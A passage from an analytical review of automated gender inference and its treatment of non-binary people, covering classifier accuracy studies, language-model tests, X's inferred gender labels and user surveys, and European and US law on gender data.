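| Training texts | Test texts | Accuracy, all authors | Accuracy, non-binary authors |
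|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 84% | 93% |
| Tumblr | Tumblr | 67% | 66% |
| Reddit | Tumblr | 37% | 33% |
| Tumblr | Reddit | 38% | 75% |
| Tumblr, then 15,000 from Reddit | Reddit | 77% | 90% |
| Reddit, then 15,000 from Tumblr | Tumblr | 52% | 62% |

The result on Reddit looks excellent, and it shows that a third class is technically easy to add. But when the researchers tested the model on the other platform, its accuracy fell almost to the third expected from guessing. Labelling every text "male" would have scored 36%.

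The 75% for non-binary authors in the fourth row is hard to interpret. The same model was right about only 24% of women's comments, and it may have labelled many of them non-binary. Without knowing how often it gave that label to men and women, we can't tell whether it could distinguish non-binary authors from others or just used the label often.

Just over 20% of the Reddit comments came from people who had stated their gender. Two annotators labelled the rest according to the subreddit, or forum, in which they appeared. There were only 12 subreddits: three for men, two for women and seven for non-binary people. Jaiswal and colleagues assume that only people of the relevant gender write in each one. That seems unlikely, since partners, parents and people who are unsure of their own gender also have reasons to comment in a forum about being non-binary.

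Even if every label were right, using a non-binary forum would be a problem because people there often discuss being non-binary, so a model can do well by detecting that subject. For example, BERT correctly labelled the comment about using "she/her and he/him but not they/them", which all three public tools misclassified, but that comment is about pronouns. A non-binary person's question about repairing a bicycle would not contain such a cue.

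The model may also have learned to recognise individual writers. The researchers describe splitting the data into training and test sets by comment rather than by writer. The Tumblr data included only 230 male bloggers, with an average of 1,491 posts each, so a random split would put posts by the same man in both sets. This might explain why accuracy on Tumblr was highest for men, at about 71%, even though they were the group with the fewest bloggers.

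Training on texts from both platforms gave 79% on Reddit and 67% on Tumblr. Jaiswal and colleagues take this, and the recovery after 15,000 extra comments, as signs that the model can generalise. But in each case the training data included texts from the test platform, so the model could have learned the habits of two sets of communities without learning anything that non-binary writers share. A better test would use comments that the same authors posted in forums unrelated to gender, with no author in both the training and test sets.

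### ChatGPT in 2023

Jaiswal and colleagues also gave ChatGPT 1,500 texts from each platform, 500 per gender group, without training it for the task. They used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

| Author | ChatGPT, Reddit | BERT, Reddit | ChatGPT, Tumblr | BERT, Tumblr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80.8% | 75.8% | 26.2% | 55.8% |
| Women | 58.4% | 73.0% | 44.6% | 60.8% |
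| Non-binary people | 87.8% | 88.4% | 48.2% | 40.6% |
| Average | 75.7% | 79.1% | 39.7% | 52.4% |

The BERT model in this table was trained on Tumblr and then on 15,000 Reddit comments. On Reddit, ChatGPT nearly matched it without seeing any labelled examples, which is consistent with the idea that many of the comments contain clues to which forum they came from. On Tumblr, where bloggers write about anything, ChatGPT averaged only six points above chance. We would expect it to do better there if it had picked up a general non-binary style of writing.

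### How non-binary people write French

Writers in French often have to mark their own gender, which might make the language much easier for a classifier. A man writes "je suis allé" for "I went" and a woman writes "je suis allée". Flesch and Burnett (2025), in *Characterizing Non-binary French*, cite earlier research in which a program that only looked for such endings after "I am" predicted Twitter users' gender more accurately than machine learning did.

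Non-binary people writing in French can avoid choosing between masculine and feminine endings in several ways. They can use a word that has the same form for everyone, such as "triste" (sad). They can combine both forms, often with a full stop, as in "content.e" (happy). Some grammars propose new endings, as in "amix" (friend). A developer might therefore hope to detect non-binary authors by searching for the full stop.

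Flesch and Burnett searched 16.8 million texts from Reddit, Twitter and three online forums for people who said they were non-binary. They checked the matches by hand and removed people who were quoting someone else or were unsure of their gender. This left 398 accounts, of which 137 had used suitable "I am" expressions, 1,564 in total.

| Form used after "I am" | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 885 | 57% |
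| Same for all genders | 406 | 26% |
| Feminine | 177 | 11% |
| Non-binary | 96 | 6% |

Of the 96 non-binary forms, 72 used the full stop, and none used the invented endings from non-binary grammars. More than half came from a single discussion thread about non-binary identities, in which only seven of the authors took part. The form seems to depend heavily on where people write.

A detector that relied on the full stop would probably be right most of the time when it labelled someone "non-binary", since few other people use the form about themselves. But only 24 of the 137 authors used any non-binary form, so the detector would misgender most of the others by classifying them as men or women based on their masculine or feminine endings.

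Individual authors also differed greatly. An algorithm that groups similar authors sorted the 21 with at least ten expressions into three groups. Two authors used mostly non-binary forms. Thirteen used masculine forms almost exclusively, so their grammar would not distinguish them from men. The other six mixed feminine and masculine forms and occasionally used a non-binary one.

Flesch and Burnett considered using this mixing as a clue. They measured it with entropy, which for an author who uses masculine forms a share p of the time and feminine forms otherwise is

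entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The score is 0 for someone who always uses the same grammatical gender and 1 for someone who uses masculine and feminine forms equally often. Nine masculine forms and one feminine form give 0.47. The researchers counted scores above 0.7 as high. Five of 23 non-binary authors, two of 19 women and two of 38 men had high scores. A program using this rule would miss 18 of the 23 non-binary authors, and four of the nine people it labelled non-binary would be men or women. Some men and women mix forms through spelling mistakes, because the endings often sound the same.

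The corpus is small and includes only people who had said online that they were non-binary. Non-binary people who have not said so online may use the non-binary forms even less. English has fewer gender cues for a classifier to use, because sentences such as "I am happy" do not mark the speaker's gender. If non-binary authors share no pattern in a language where writers must choose an ending, they probably do not share one in English.

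### Newer language models and the option not to answer

Recent tests of language models have mostly examined which gender the models assign to an author when the text gives little or no evidence of it. The results depend heavily on which answers the researchers allow.

Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six decision models, language models that return a probability for each option in a fixed list so that other software can act on the answer. He wrote eight short phrases in the style of a child, such as "Today we lerned about volcanos in class", and intended them to contain no clue to the writer's gender. In the first test, the models had to choose between a female, a male and a non-binary writer. In the second, they could also answer that the writer's gender could not be told from the phrase. Havinga varied the wording and the order of the options.

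| Model and maker | "Girl" when forced to choose | "Can't tell" when offered |
|---|---|---|
| clef-flash (Cloudflare) | 85% | 100% |
| granite-switch (IBM) | 82% | 79% |
| Kev (Jared Palmer) | 57% | 100% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | About 55% | 100% |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 47% | 92% |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 40% | 100% |

Clef-flash always answered "can't tell" when it had that option. Someone who ran only the forced choice would have concluded that the model assumes most children who write about volcanoes are girls. The test used only eight phrases, and nobody checked with readers that they were free of gender clues, but the change in answers is large enough to matter to anyone designing such a test.

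Jev's most common answer under the forced choice was "non-binary", at 47%, but it switched to "can't tell" for all of these phrases once that was an option, so "non-binary" had apparently stood for "unknown". The share also varied with the wording of the question, from 60% when Jev was asked to imagine a writer to 33% when it was asked who had most likely written the phrase. The overall share was 66% in the previous version of the model, so an application could count fewer non-binary people after a routine update.

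Havinga also tried a confidence threshold from TypeSafe's documentation, which requires a probability of at least two-thirds when there are three options. It removed all but three of clef-flash's 123 "girl" answers. But a threshold doesn't remove answers that a model gives confidently without evidence, and 70 of granite-switch's 144 answers were still "girl" and 18 "boy", although it usually chose "can't tell" when that was available.

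The models abstained less often when a phrase fit a stereotype, such as one about ballet lessons with a cousin called Sarah. For phrases associated with girls, Kev answered "can't tell" in 75% of cases and Jev in 65%, compared with 20% for pplx-decider and 4% for granite-switch. The model a company chooses therefore largely determines whether a boy who likes ballet gets the wrong label.

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, used similar phrases with ten chat models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They asked each model to imagine the writer and give "a name, an age and a gender", and repeated every request ten times. The prompt did not mention declining to answer. They coded "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5, and measured how far the average answer was from the stereotype, on a scale from 0 to 1.

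All ten models mostly followed the stereotypes. Qwen3.6 attributed all 20 masculine phrases to a boy, which gave it a distance of 0 from the stereotype. Mistral Small 4 had the largest distance for masculine phrases, at 0.39. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had distances of about 0.1 for both kinds of phrase. Three models departed from the stereotype significantly more often for feminine phrases, two did so for masculine phrases, and five showed no clear difference. Three of the 20 phrases of each kind stated the writer's gender, which lowered the distances.

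Because of this coding, the scores don't show how often the models answered "non-binary". A score of 0.12 for masculine phrases could mean that 12% of the answers were "girl", or that 24% were "non-binary". Treating non-binary as the midpoint between boy and girl makes averages easy to calculate, but it assumes a view of gender that many non-binary people would reject.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) made a more serious version of this mistake in *On the Privacy of LLMs*. They asked ten models to infer personal details from 525 synthetic conversations, and counted any answer about gender other than "male" or "female" as "non-binary". A model that declined to guess would therefore be marked correct for a non-binary person but not for a man. Accuracy on non-binary authors could rise because a model had become more cautious, even if it was no better at recognising them.

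None of these three studies used texts by real authors who had stated their gender, so they show assumptions in the models but do not measure how often the models are right about non-binary people. The reasons that models give can also rest on stereotypes. In the example from *Stop Tracking Me!* in which a model guessed that a Reddit author was a man, it also cited the author's role as treasurer of a canoe club, on the grounds that men typically hold that position.

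### Authors and the people they write about

Language models do much better when asked for the gender of someone mentioned in the text. In *Do They Understand Them?*, models read a name and a pronoun and had to choose male, female or non-binary. Across 19,800 sentences, GPT-4o was right 99.2% of the time and the weakest model, Qwen-Turbo, 85.3%. On neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe"), all five models scored between 87% and 100%.

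The pronoun supplied the answer, so these scores don't show that the models could identify a non-binary author. The test also treats "he" as proof that someone is male, so it would mislabel a non-binary person who uses "he".

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* validated its classifier on 9,600 generated stories whose subject had a stated gender. The classifier matched that gender in 90.5% of cases, returned "none" in 4.0% and gave the other gender in 5.5%. This is good evidence that it can identify a subject's gender from names, titles and pronouns, but not that it can infer the writer's gender.

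Models sometimes infer an author's gender without being asked. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or comedy, mainly to see whether the models changed the gender of the people mentioned. The models rarely did so when the original used "he" or "she", but they often added a gendered pronoun when it used "they" or no pronoun.

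The models also assigned genders to some authors whose texts did not state one. One text began "Kelsey and I are getting married" and called Kelsey a future wife. Gemini's comic version had her making "an honest man" of the author, although the text did not say the author was a man. Another rewrite called a barber's satisfied customer "he." Kotek and colleagues did not measure how often this happened to authors, but such cases and several other unplanned errors together made up 2.2% of the data. The rate is low, but a rewriting tool has no gender field where a user could notice and correct the guess.

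### The case for and against a third class

Flesch and Burnett give two main reasons for including non-binary people in gender inference. The first is recognition, since a system with two categories treats everyone else as if they did not exist. The second is that governments and campaigners rely on statistics, and a study of harassment in online forums that has no non-binary category can't show whether non-binary people are harassed more than others.

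A third class might not produce better statistics, because even a low error rate is a problem when a group is small. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 users are non-binary, about the same share as among the scholars surveyed by Lockhart and colleagues. Suppose also that a classifier recognises 90% of them, as the best transferred BERT model did, and wrongly labels 5% of men and women non-binary, a rate chosen here only for illustration. It would find 72 of the 80 non-binary users but add 496 men and women, for a total of 568. That is about seven times the true number, and about seven in eight of the people with the label would be men or women.

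A researcher who knew both error rates could correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that gives (5.68% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 0.8%, the true share. But if the researcher believed the false positive rate was 4%, the corrected share would be 2.0%, more than twice the true figure. BERT's sharp drop in performance from Reddit to Tumblr shows that error rates can change a lot between platforms, so a correction this sensitive to them would be hard to trust.

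The third class also puts very different people under one label. Flesch and Burnett used terms including agender, bigender, demiboy and genderfluid to find non-binary authors. They acknowledge that any set of categories will exclude some people, and that "non-binary" has no agreed definition.

The classifier might also create a new stereotype. To use the non-binary label, it needs features it associates with non-binary people, and in the Reddit data the easiest to find are probably words about gender. It would then tend to recognise non-binary people when they write about being non-binary and label them as men or women the rest of the time. Generated text already has a similar problem. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people of different genders see ChatGPT, non-binary and transgender participants found its responses to prompts about non-binary people condescending and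 stereotypical. One participant objected to "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle".

A model can also single out non-binary people by refusing to use the label. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, some models declined to rate how well a physical feature fitted a non-binary person, giving reasons such as "non-binary people can have any eye shape, just like anyone else". The same is true of men and women, but the models rated features for them much more often.

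Flesch and Burnett propose a compromise for French. Their system would combine grammatical gender with explicit statements such as "I'm non-binary", have people check samples, and return "unknown gender" in unclear cases. They would accept missing many authors to get fewer wrong labels. This seems the most defensible form of a third class, because it relies mainly on what people have said about themselves. It also keeps "non-binary" separate from "unknown", unlike Jev and the scoring rule used by Makhlouf and colleagues.

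The compromise still doesn't solve the problem of counting. People who state their gender online may differ from those who don't, and the system would provide the least information about non-binary people who don't state theirs. A classifier based on style is meant to find these people, but nobody can check its guesses about them without asking them.

### The risk of exposure

Some non-binary people have good reason not to disclose their gender. Flesch and Burnett warn that where governments have policies against transgender or non-binary people, officials could use gender inference to identify and persecute them. An employer or a relative could also misuse it. A classifier with a third class can reveal that someone is non-binary, whereas a binary classifier can only label them a man or a woman, which is insulting but does not expose them in this way.

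Greater accuracy would therefore increase this danger for people who have not disclosed their gender. Errors could also endanger people, because a hostile official might act on a false label. In the example of 10,000 users, 496 men and women would come under suspicion along with the 72 non-binary people.

General language models make such inference easy, since anyone can paste in a person's posts and ask. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, reports that they let people without special skills infer undisclosed facts from ordinary conversation. It found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with this kind of indirect inference. Even if a company leaves the third class out of its own product, a user can still add "non-binary" to a prompt. How much the user could learn is uncertain, given the poor results on Tumblr in 2023 and the lack of newer tests on real non-binary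 authors.

Research data can also expose people. A corpus for training a non-binary class labels its texts as written by non-binary people, and readers may be able to find the author of a quoted sentence with a search engine. Flesch and Burnett released only the "I am" expressions from their corpus, anonymised and with a few words of context, and accepted that this would make their study harder for other researchers to reproduce.

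## Surveys of people classified by platforms, and their legal position

Most people whose gender a program has classified never see the label. X users can look theirs up, so researchers have been able to ask them whether it is right and how they feel about being labelled.

### How X assigns a gender

X users can enter a gender in their profiles. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, quote X's notice to those who haven't, in which X says it associates a gender with the account "based on your profile and activity". X tells advertisers that it takes the genders some people have entered and extends them to other accounts by "account likeness". So the stated genders seem to serve as training labels, and a user who hasn't entered one gets the gender of people with similar accounts.

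Many kinds of data could count towards that likeness. X's *Additional information about data processing*, in a copy from April 2024, lists the data X uses to make inferences, including public information, location, clicks on links, cookies, data from advertisers and the accounts a user exchanges direct messages with. X uses the inferences to choose advertisements, suggest accounts and rank the posts in a user's timeline, so a wrongly inferred gender could affect more than advertising.

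Outsiders can't tell how much of this depends on text. If X labels a woman "male", the reason may be her posts about politics, the men she follows or the links she clicks. Researchers also can't easily compare X's labels with users' posts, because X's interface for outside programs does not directly provide gender data, according to *Configuring Your Account*, a help page from the social media analysis company Sprout Social. Surveys can therefore show how often X's labels are wrong, but not whether the errors come from predicting gender from text.

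Twitter had been selling gender targeting for nearly five years before it showed users their labels in a May 2017 update, which Bustle's *Twitter Is Guessing People's Genders For Ad Targeting* describes. Users could edit the guess or write in a different gender, as BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Has Been Guessing Your Gender And People Are Pissed* reported. Until then, the main evidence of accuracy had come from Twitter itself. Underwood wrote in 2012 that a panel of human testers had found the predictions more than 90% accurate. But the testers could only judge each user's gender as strangers, so the figure measures how often the predictions matched their judgments.

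To find the label on a computer, users have to click through "More", "Settings and Privacy", "Your Account" and "Account Information", then enter their password. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found no way to reach it in the mobile app.

### How often users say the label is wrong

The first survey was a small pilot, reported in *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021). In May 2020, the researchers asked Twitter users to check their gender labels, and 109 responded in four days. Twitter had misgendered 19% of them. The researchers recruited respondents through their own Twitter posts, and LGBTQ+ people were probably overrepresented, so this percentage is not a reliable estimate for Twitter users in general. The survey also found that 61% of respondents did not know whether they had ever given Twitter their gender.

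For the larger survey, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recruited X users in November 2023 through Prolific, a service that pays research participants. The sample size is 1,523 in the abstract but 1,553 in the methods section. They measured misgendering only among people who did not report entering a gender when they registered, roughly half of the sample. These respondents logged in, looked up the gender label X had given them and judged whether it was right.

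The table omits the paper's subgroup counts that do not add up. It also corrects the number of wrong labels for cisgender respondents from 52 to 38, because 599 of the 637 had correct labels. The corrected figure is consistent with the 6% the paper reports and with the total of 72 wrong labels among women and men.

| Respondents | Number | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 367 | 47 | 13% |
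| Men | 355 | 25 | 7% |
| Straight | 457 | 24 | 5% |
| Cisgender | 637 | 38 | 6% |
| Non-cisgender | 86 | 34 | 40% |

Overall, X assigned the correct gender to 90% of these people, close to the accuracy Twitter claimed in 2012. The true accuracy of its guesses may be lower. If many respondents had entered a gender and forgotten doing so, as the pilot suggests, some of the correct labels were their own answers.

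The rows for women and men seem to reflect respondents' sex, because they include people with other gender identities. When the researchers removed everyone who identified outside the two categories, 26 of the remaining 339 women and 13 of the remaining 341 men had wrong labels. Subtraction shows that X had mislabelled 33 of the 42 people removed, or 79%. The other nine may have included transgender men and women with the right label, people who had written in their own gender, or people who did not mind their label.

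Removing these 42 people also weakens the finding about women, shrinking the gap between women and men from about six percentage points to four. That gap is not statistically significant under the stricter of the two corrections the researchers used for multiple testing, while the gap for non-cisgender respondents is significant under both.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues then used logistic regression to separate the influences. The model estimated the odds of a correct label from sex, sexual orientation and gender expression together, allowing for age, continent, time spent on X and main topic. The term "non-cisgender" in this model refers to gender expression, so it isn't quite the same as being transgender or non-binary. Its coefficient was −2.00, which means that

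odds of a correct label are multiplied by e^(−2.00) ≈ 0.14

This raises a 6% chance of a wrong label to about 32%. Sexual orientation had a clear effect when tested alone, and X mislabelled about 18% of respondents who were not straight. In the combined model, neither sexual orientation nor sex had a significant effect. It seems that X does worse with gay and bisexual users mainly because more of them have an unconventional gender expression.

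The sample limits how far these rates apply elsewhere. Everyone took the survey in English, 61% lived in Europe and 27.5% in Africa, and the average age was about 31. Only 3.1% of the full sample, or about 48 people, identified as non-binary.

### What users think of getting a label

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also asked the full sample, "Should Twitter assume your gender?" About a quarter were neutral. Among the rest, 74% disagreed, so a little over half of all respondents objected. Respondents also described in their own words how they felt about being unable to remove their gender from Twitter, and three researchers converted the answers to a scale. Excluding neutral answers, 78% were negative. This percentage is only a rough guide, because another table in the paper implies much stronger opinions on this question.

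People with a wrong label were more critical. Their odds of giving a more favourable answer were 37% lower than other people's on the first question and 68% lower on the second. The researchers conclude that knowing about the error leads to aversion. That is plausible, but in these models they controlled for sex and sexual orientation, not gender identity or expression. Non-binary people are more likely to get a wrong label, and many would presumably dislike automatic gendering even if they had never checked their own label. This may explain some of the difference.

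Respondents' comments were mainly about harm, privacy and surprise. Many who mentioned harm were thinking of harm to other people. One wrote that the practice didn't bother them because they were not transgender, but that it could be "quite harmful" to a trans person. Others objected to profiling of any kind, including some whom the platform had presumably labelled correctly. Better accuracy would not address their objection, and might make the practice feel more intrusive.

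One woman whom X had labelled male suspected that her posts about research and politics were the reason. She asked, "is twitter implying that these are male activities and not female?" Her theory fits the findings of corpus experiments on topic, but no one outside X can check it.

There are also points in X's favour. Most people either enter their own gender or are labelled correctly, and most of those labelled correctly told the researchers they were fine with it. X also says that without such inferences people would find it harder to discover content that interests them. The survey did not test this claim, and X does not distinguish the contribution of gender from that of interests or language.

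### What non-binary people say about language technology

The X survey included few non-binary people and reported little about them separately. Dev and colleagues surveyed only non-binary people and asked them about language technology in general. They advertised through social media and mailing lists, and 19 people who were familiar with AI replied. Most were researchers, software engineers or students. All but two were white, and none were Black, Latinx or Indigenous.

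Respondents tried three kinds of program: one that finds the names of people and organisations in a text, one that works out which words refer to the same person, and one that translates. The researchers asked whether respondents could think of bad outcomes for non-binary people, and gave no examples of harm to avoid suggesting answers. Of the 19 respondents, 16 could think of bad outcomes for each of the first two kinds of program, and 17 could for translation.

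Many answers described specific failures. The name finder did not recognise "A Boyd" as a person, though some non-binary people choose a single letter as a first name. Respondents worried that an employer's software could reject such an applicant for having no name. In "Alice Smith plays for the soccer team. They scored the most goals", the second program linked "they" to the team. For translation, one respondent imagined a clinic's messaging system that applied male terms to a non-binary patient, so nobody asked about pregnancy before prescribing a drug.

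Respondents then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how badly each program's portrayal of non-binary people could affect lives. Eleven of the 17 who answered gave translation a 4 or 5, compared with nine for the program that links words and four for the name finder.

When asked what else could erase non-binary people, one survey respondent named "any model that attempts to classify gender", including models with a third class. Another objected to how systems handle change. If a model misgenders people because it has a record of their old names, it treats gender as fixed, and anyone who corrects it has to mark themselves as an exception.

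The survey is good evidence of what informed non-binary people worry about. It can't show how common the problems are, because Dev and colleagues asked a small, unusual group what could happen. They describe it as a test of their survey design, and planned to reach people who know less about AI and are less fluent in English.

### The harms of a forced choice

The best-documented harm in these surveys and related experiments is erasure, which Dev and colleagues define as hiding or invalidating non-binary identities. A program that can only label people male or female does this by design. Dev and colleagues also describe a cycle in which programs learn from text that seldom mentions non-binary people, readers take the output as accurate, and writers and later programs repeat the omission.

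They measured the first stage of the cycle. English Wikipedia in March 2021 contained "he" more than 15 million times and "she" 4.8 million times, but the neopronoun "xe" only about 4,500 times, mostly as the name of a company. They then gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. ___ was feeling sick", and checked whether it filled the gap with the matching pronoun. It did so in 86% of cases after "his", 79% after "her" and 52% after "their", and never for the two neopronouns tested. The score for "they" may be lower partly because standard English doesn't allow "they was". BERT is also an old model. Nobody has shown that its errors changed what people wrote, so the later stages of the cycle remain unproven.

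The interview study *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* found erasure of non-binary people in a more recent system, ChatGPT. Before the interviews, its researchers had ChatGPT write 40 stories about "a person" in situations such as buying a car, going through college or applying for jobs. The main character was "she" in 22 stories and "he" in 15, and had no pronoun in the other three. Non-binary characters appeared only when the prompt asked for them.

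Those 40 stories also contain stereotypes. Being misgendered came up as a challenge 13 times, and one character's new car was "a reflection of their fluid identity". Some features that look like stereotypes of non-binary people also appeared in the stories about women and men. The researchers counted 21 references to resilience in the stories about non-binary characters, 27 in those about women and 16 in those about men. The experiment studied fictional characters rather than people classified by platforms. Gender classifiers may plausibly strengthen stereotypes among people who see their labels, as the example of the woman who wrote about politics suggests, but no survey has tested this.

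The evidence of distress is weaker than the prominence of the issue in the debate might suggest. The X survey measured opinions and used no wellbeing scale. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues rely on earlier psychological research to claim that repeated misgendering damages self-esteem and makes people feel stigmatised. The 2021 paper also cites research in which many people considered misgendering by a machine worse than misgendering by a person. The risk should not be dismissed, but it is unknown how much distress a label deep in X's settings causes, especially for people who never look at it.

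Loss of control can be partly observed. Anyone can count the steps it takes to reach the label, and most people in the pilot did not know whether they had supplied it. Whether this harms people whose label is correct depends on how much they value deciding what others know about them. Many of the people who complained about privacy evidently valued this a good deal.

Mistargeted services are the least studied harm, since neither X survey recorded which advertisements mislabelled people saw. The 2021 paper points out that advertising can work well despite many classification errors, so platforms have little commercial reason to correct them. Correct labels might not be better either, as one respondent to Dev and colleagues feared "predatory or adversarial advertising" aimed at non-binary people.

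### Sign-up forms and what lies behind them

A form can require users to choose between two genders before any program guesses theirs. Non-binary users then have to misgender themselves to continue, and their answers can end up as training labels.

A longer list of options doesn't necessarily solve this, because a platform may show users one set of categories and use another internally. Facebook, the best-known example, added more than 50 gender options in 2014. The communication researcher Rena Bivens traced ten years of Facebook's software in *The Gender Binary Will Not Be Deprogrammed* (2017) and found that the site still converted custom genders internally to fit a binary, which suited advertisers. Advertisers therefore saw something different from the gender on these users' profiles.

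X may have a similar mismatch. It does not explain whether advertisements aimed at males or at females can reach a user who writes in "non-binary" as their gender.

Advertising doesn't require everyone to have a label. Google's *About demographic targeting* describes an "Unknown" category for people whose demographics Google has not determined, which is a form of abstention. This category is selected by default, and Google warns advertisers that excluding it could keep a substantial number of people from seeing their ads.

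### Gender data in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data such as health, religion and sexual orientation, but not to gender. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues observe that this seems odd, because most legal systems prohibit gender discrimination and many of their respondents considered gender personal. Discrimination law applies when a company uses gender to refuse someone a job or a service, but people can rarely prove that a hidden gender label affected the decision.

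A company can process ordinary personal data without consent if it has one of several other legal grounds. X relies on "legitimate interests" for its inferences, which applies unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh the company's interest. X argues that inferences make its service more useful and its advertising more valuable, and that users are protected because they can review and change the inferences. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues reply that nobody has shown gender inference to be necessary, and that a right to change a label does little to help people who don't know it exists.

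The GDPR also gives people a right to rectification, the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied it to gender in March 2025, in a case called Deldits. According to the court's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), Hungary had granted refugee status to an Iranian whose medical certificates described a person born female with a male gender identity, and then entered "female" in the asylum register. The court ruled that the authority keeping the register had to correct an inaccurate entry. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Rules on Right of Rectification of Gender Identity* explains that the authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but not for proof of surgery.

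The right of rectification applies to companies as well as public authorities, so Deldits should strengthen the position of a man whom X has labelled female. However, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues consider it unclear whether inferred data always count as personal data. Correcting a label also means disclosing one's gender to the company, which some people avoided at registration for good reason. Finally, Deldits concerned a man who wanted the entry "male", so it did not settle whether an organisation with two categories has to add a third.

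What a label is supposed to record is also open to dispute. In a later Hungarian case, described by EU Law Analysis (2026), a claimant who wanted "male" changed to "female" argued that the register recorded "sex" and not "sex at birth", so it should reflect the gender in which she lived. A platform could argue the opposite about its own label, saying that it predicts which advertisements will interest a user and is not a statement about identity. On the performative view, that would be a fairer description of the output, but it is hard to reconcile with a settings page that calls the label "gender".

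The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of the systems that recommend content. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of these systems that does not use profiling, and users who choose it should get a timeline that inferred gender does not affect. The Act bans advertising based on profiling with special categories of data, but gender isn't one of them, so targeting by gender remains legal.

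Disclosure helps only if people read it and have an acceptable alternative. Many survey respondents were surprised that X assigned genders, although X describes the practice on its website. Telling non-binary users that they are "female" for advertising doesn't give them a better category. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to consider requiring consent, or banning gender classification in some contexts. They doubt that X will change voluntarily.

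### The ruling on compulsory titles

The strongest legal argument against forced-choice forms comes from a dispute with SNCF Connect, the French railway's sales company, which required customers buying train tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of 64 people, according to ILGA-Europe's *Joint statement welcoming CJEU judgment to halt unlawful gender title collection*. The authority rejected the complaint in 2021, according to SCL's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), and Mousse appealed to France's Council of State, which referred the case to the EU court.

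The railway wanted titles so that it could address customers personally in its commercial messages. Mousse argued that nobody needs a title to travel by train, and that the GDPR allows companies to collect only the data they need. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) reports that the court agreed on 9 January 2025 that a title was not "objectively indispensable" to the contract. The company could use inclusive greetings instead, as European Interest's *European Court rules asking train customers to reveal their gender identity* also highlights. ILGA-Europe, which campaigns for LGBTI rights, welcomed the ruling and stressed the risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

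The ruling leaves room for a company to ask about gender when it needs the answer for a particular purpose, and an optional question raises fewer problems than a compulsory one. The case did not involve inference, but it would be strange if a company that may not demand a customer's gender for the sake of friendlier emails were free to guess it for the same purpose. A social media platform would probably reply that it funds its service through targeted advertising, whereas a railway sells tickets. The main question that Mousse leaves open for platforms such as X is how much weight that reply deserves.

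### The American order on two sexes

In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14168 on 20 January 2025, eleven days after the Mousse judgment. The order states that the government recognises two sexes, male and female, and that they cannot change. It requires federal agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender", to offer only "male" and "female" on forms that ask for sex, and to stop asking about gender identity. Passports must show the holder's sex as the order defines it.

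The order presents this as a defence of women. It argues that replacing sex with gender identity has let men into women's spaces, such as shelters, and that law and science need a stable biological definition. Unlike the folk view, it distinguishes sex from gender, and it holds that only sex should count for federal purposes.

Transgender and non-binary people challenged the passport rule in court, arguing that it discriminates against them and that carrying a document that doesn't match how they live exposes them to harassment when they travel. In November 2025 the Supreme Court let the government enforce the rule while the case continued, and compared showing a person's sex at birth to showing their country of birth. On that reasoning, an entry can be accurate as a historical fact even if it misdescribes the holder's gender. In Deldits, by contrast, the European court treated the entry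 in that case as information about gender identity, and so found it inaccurate.

The order binds federal agencies and does not regulate how X or any other company classifies its users. It could still affect classifiers indirectly. If federal surveys stop asking about gender identity, researchers will lose a source of self-identified labels with more than two categories, and will find it harder to notice whom a binary classifier misclassifies using the datasets that remain.

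## Studies of consequences: research findings, fairness checks and alternatives

Gender labels also matter to people whom no program has classified, because researchers and auditors use them to draw general conclusions. Shugars and colleagues (2024), in *Categorizing the non-categorical*, examined how much those conclusions depend on the method of labelling. They matched a large panel of X users to US voter records and used several methods to classify those who were active in 2021: the sex in the voter file, the pronouns or gendered terms in users' profiles, and manual inspection of the accounts.

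When the researchers used the voter file, men appeared to get more attention for their posts than women. When they used pronouns, people who listed "she/her" got more attention than people who listed "he/him". People who listed "they/them" or a mixture such as "he/they" got less than either group, according to Rutgers School of Communication and Information's *Research Misidentifying Gender in Online Content May Result in Exacerbating Gendered Disparities*. Nobody could have identified this third group from the voter file because it included only two genders.

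Wrong labels are probably not the main reason for the reversal, since the pronouns in people's profiles often agreed with the voter file. But the pronoun comparison leaves out everyone who lists no pronouns, and that alone can reverse a result. In this invented example, every label is correct:

| Users | Men | Average likes, men | Women | Average likes, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List no pronouns | 950 | 12.0 | 900 | 9.0 |
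| List pronouns | 50 | 10.0 | 100 | 13.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 11.9 | 1,000 | 9.4 |

Men are ahead overall and women are ahead among those who list pronouns. Both findings are true, but of different people.

In this study, hand coding agreed less well with users' stated pronouns than the voter file did, even though researchers often treat hand coding as the best way to establish users' gender. Some users also added, removed or changed gendered terms in their profiles over time, so even a label based on a person's own words can go out of date.

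### Who lists pronouns

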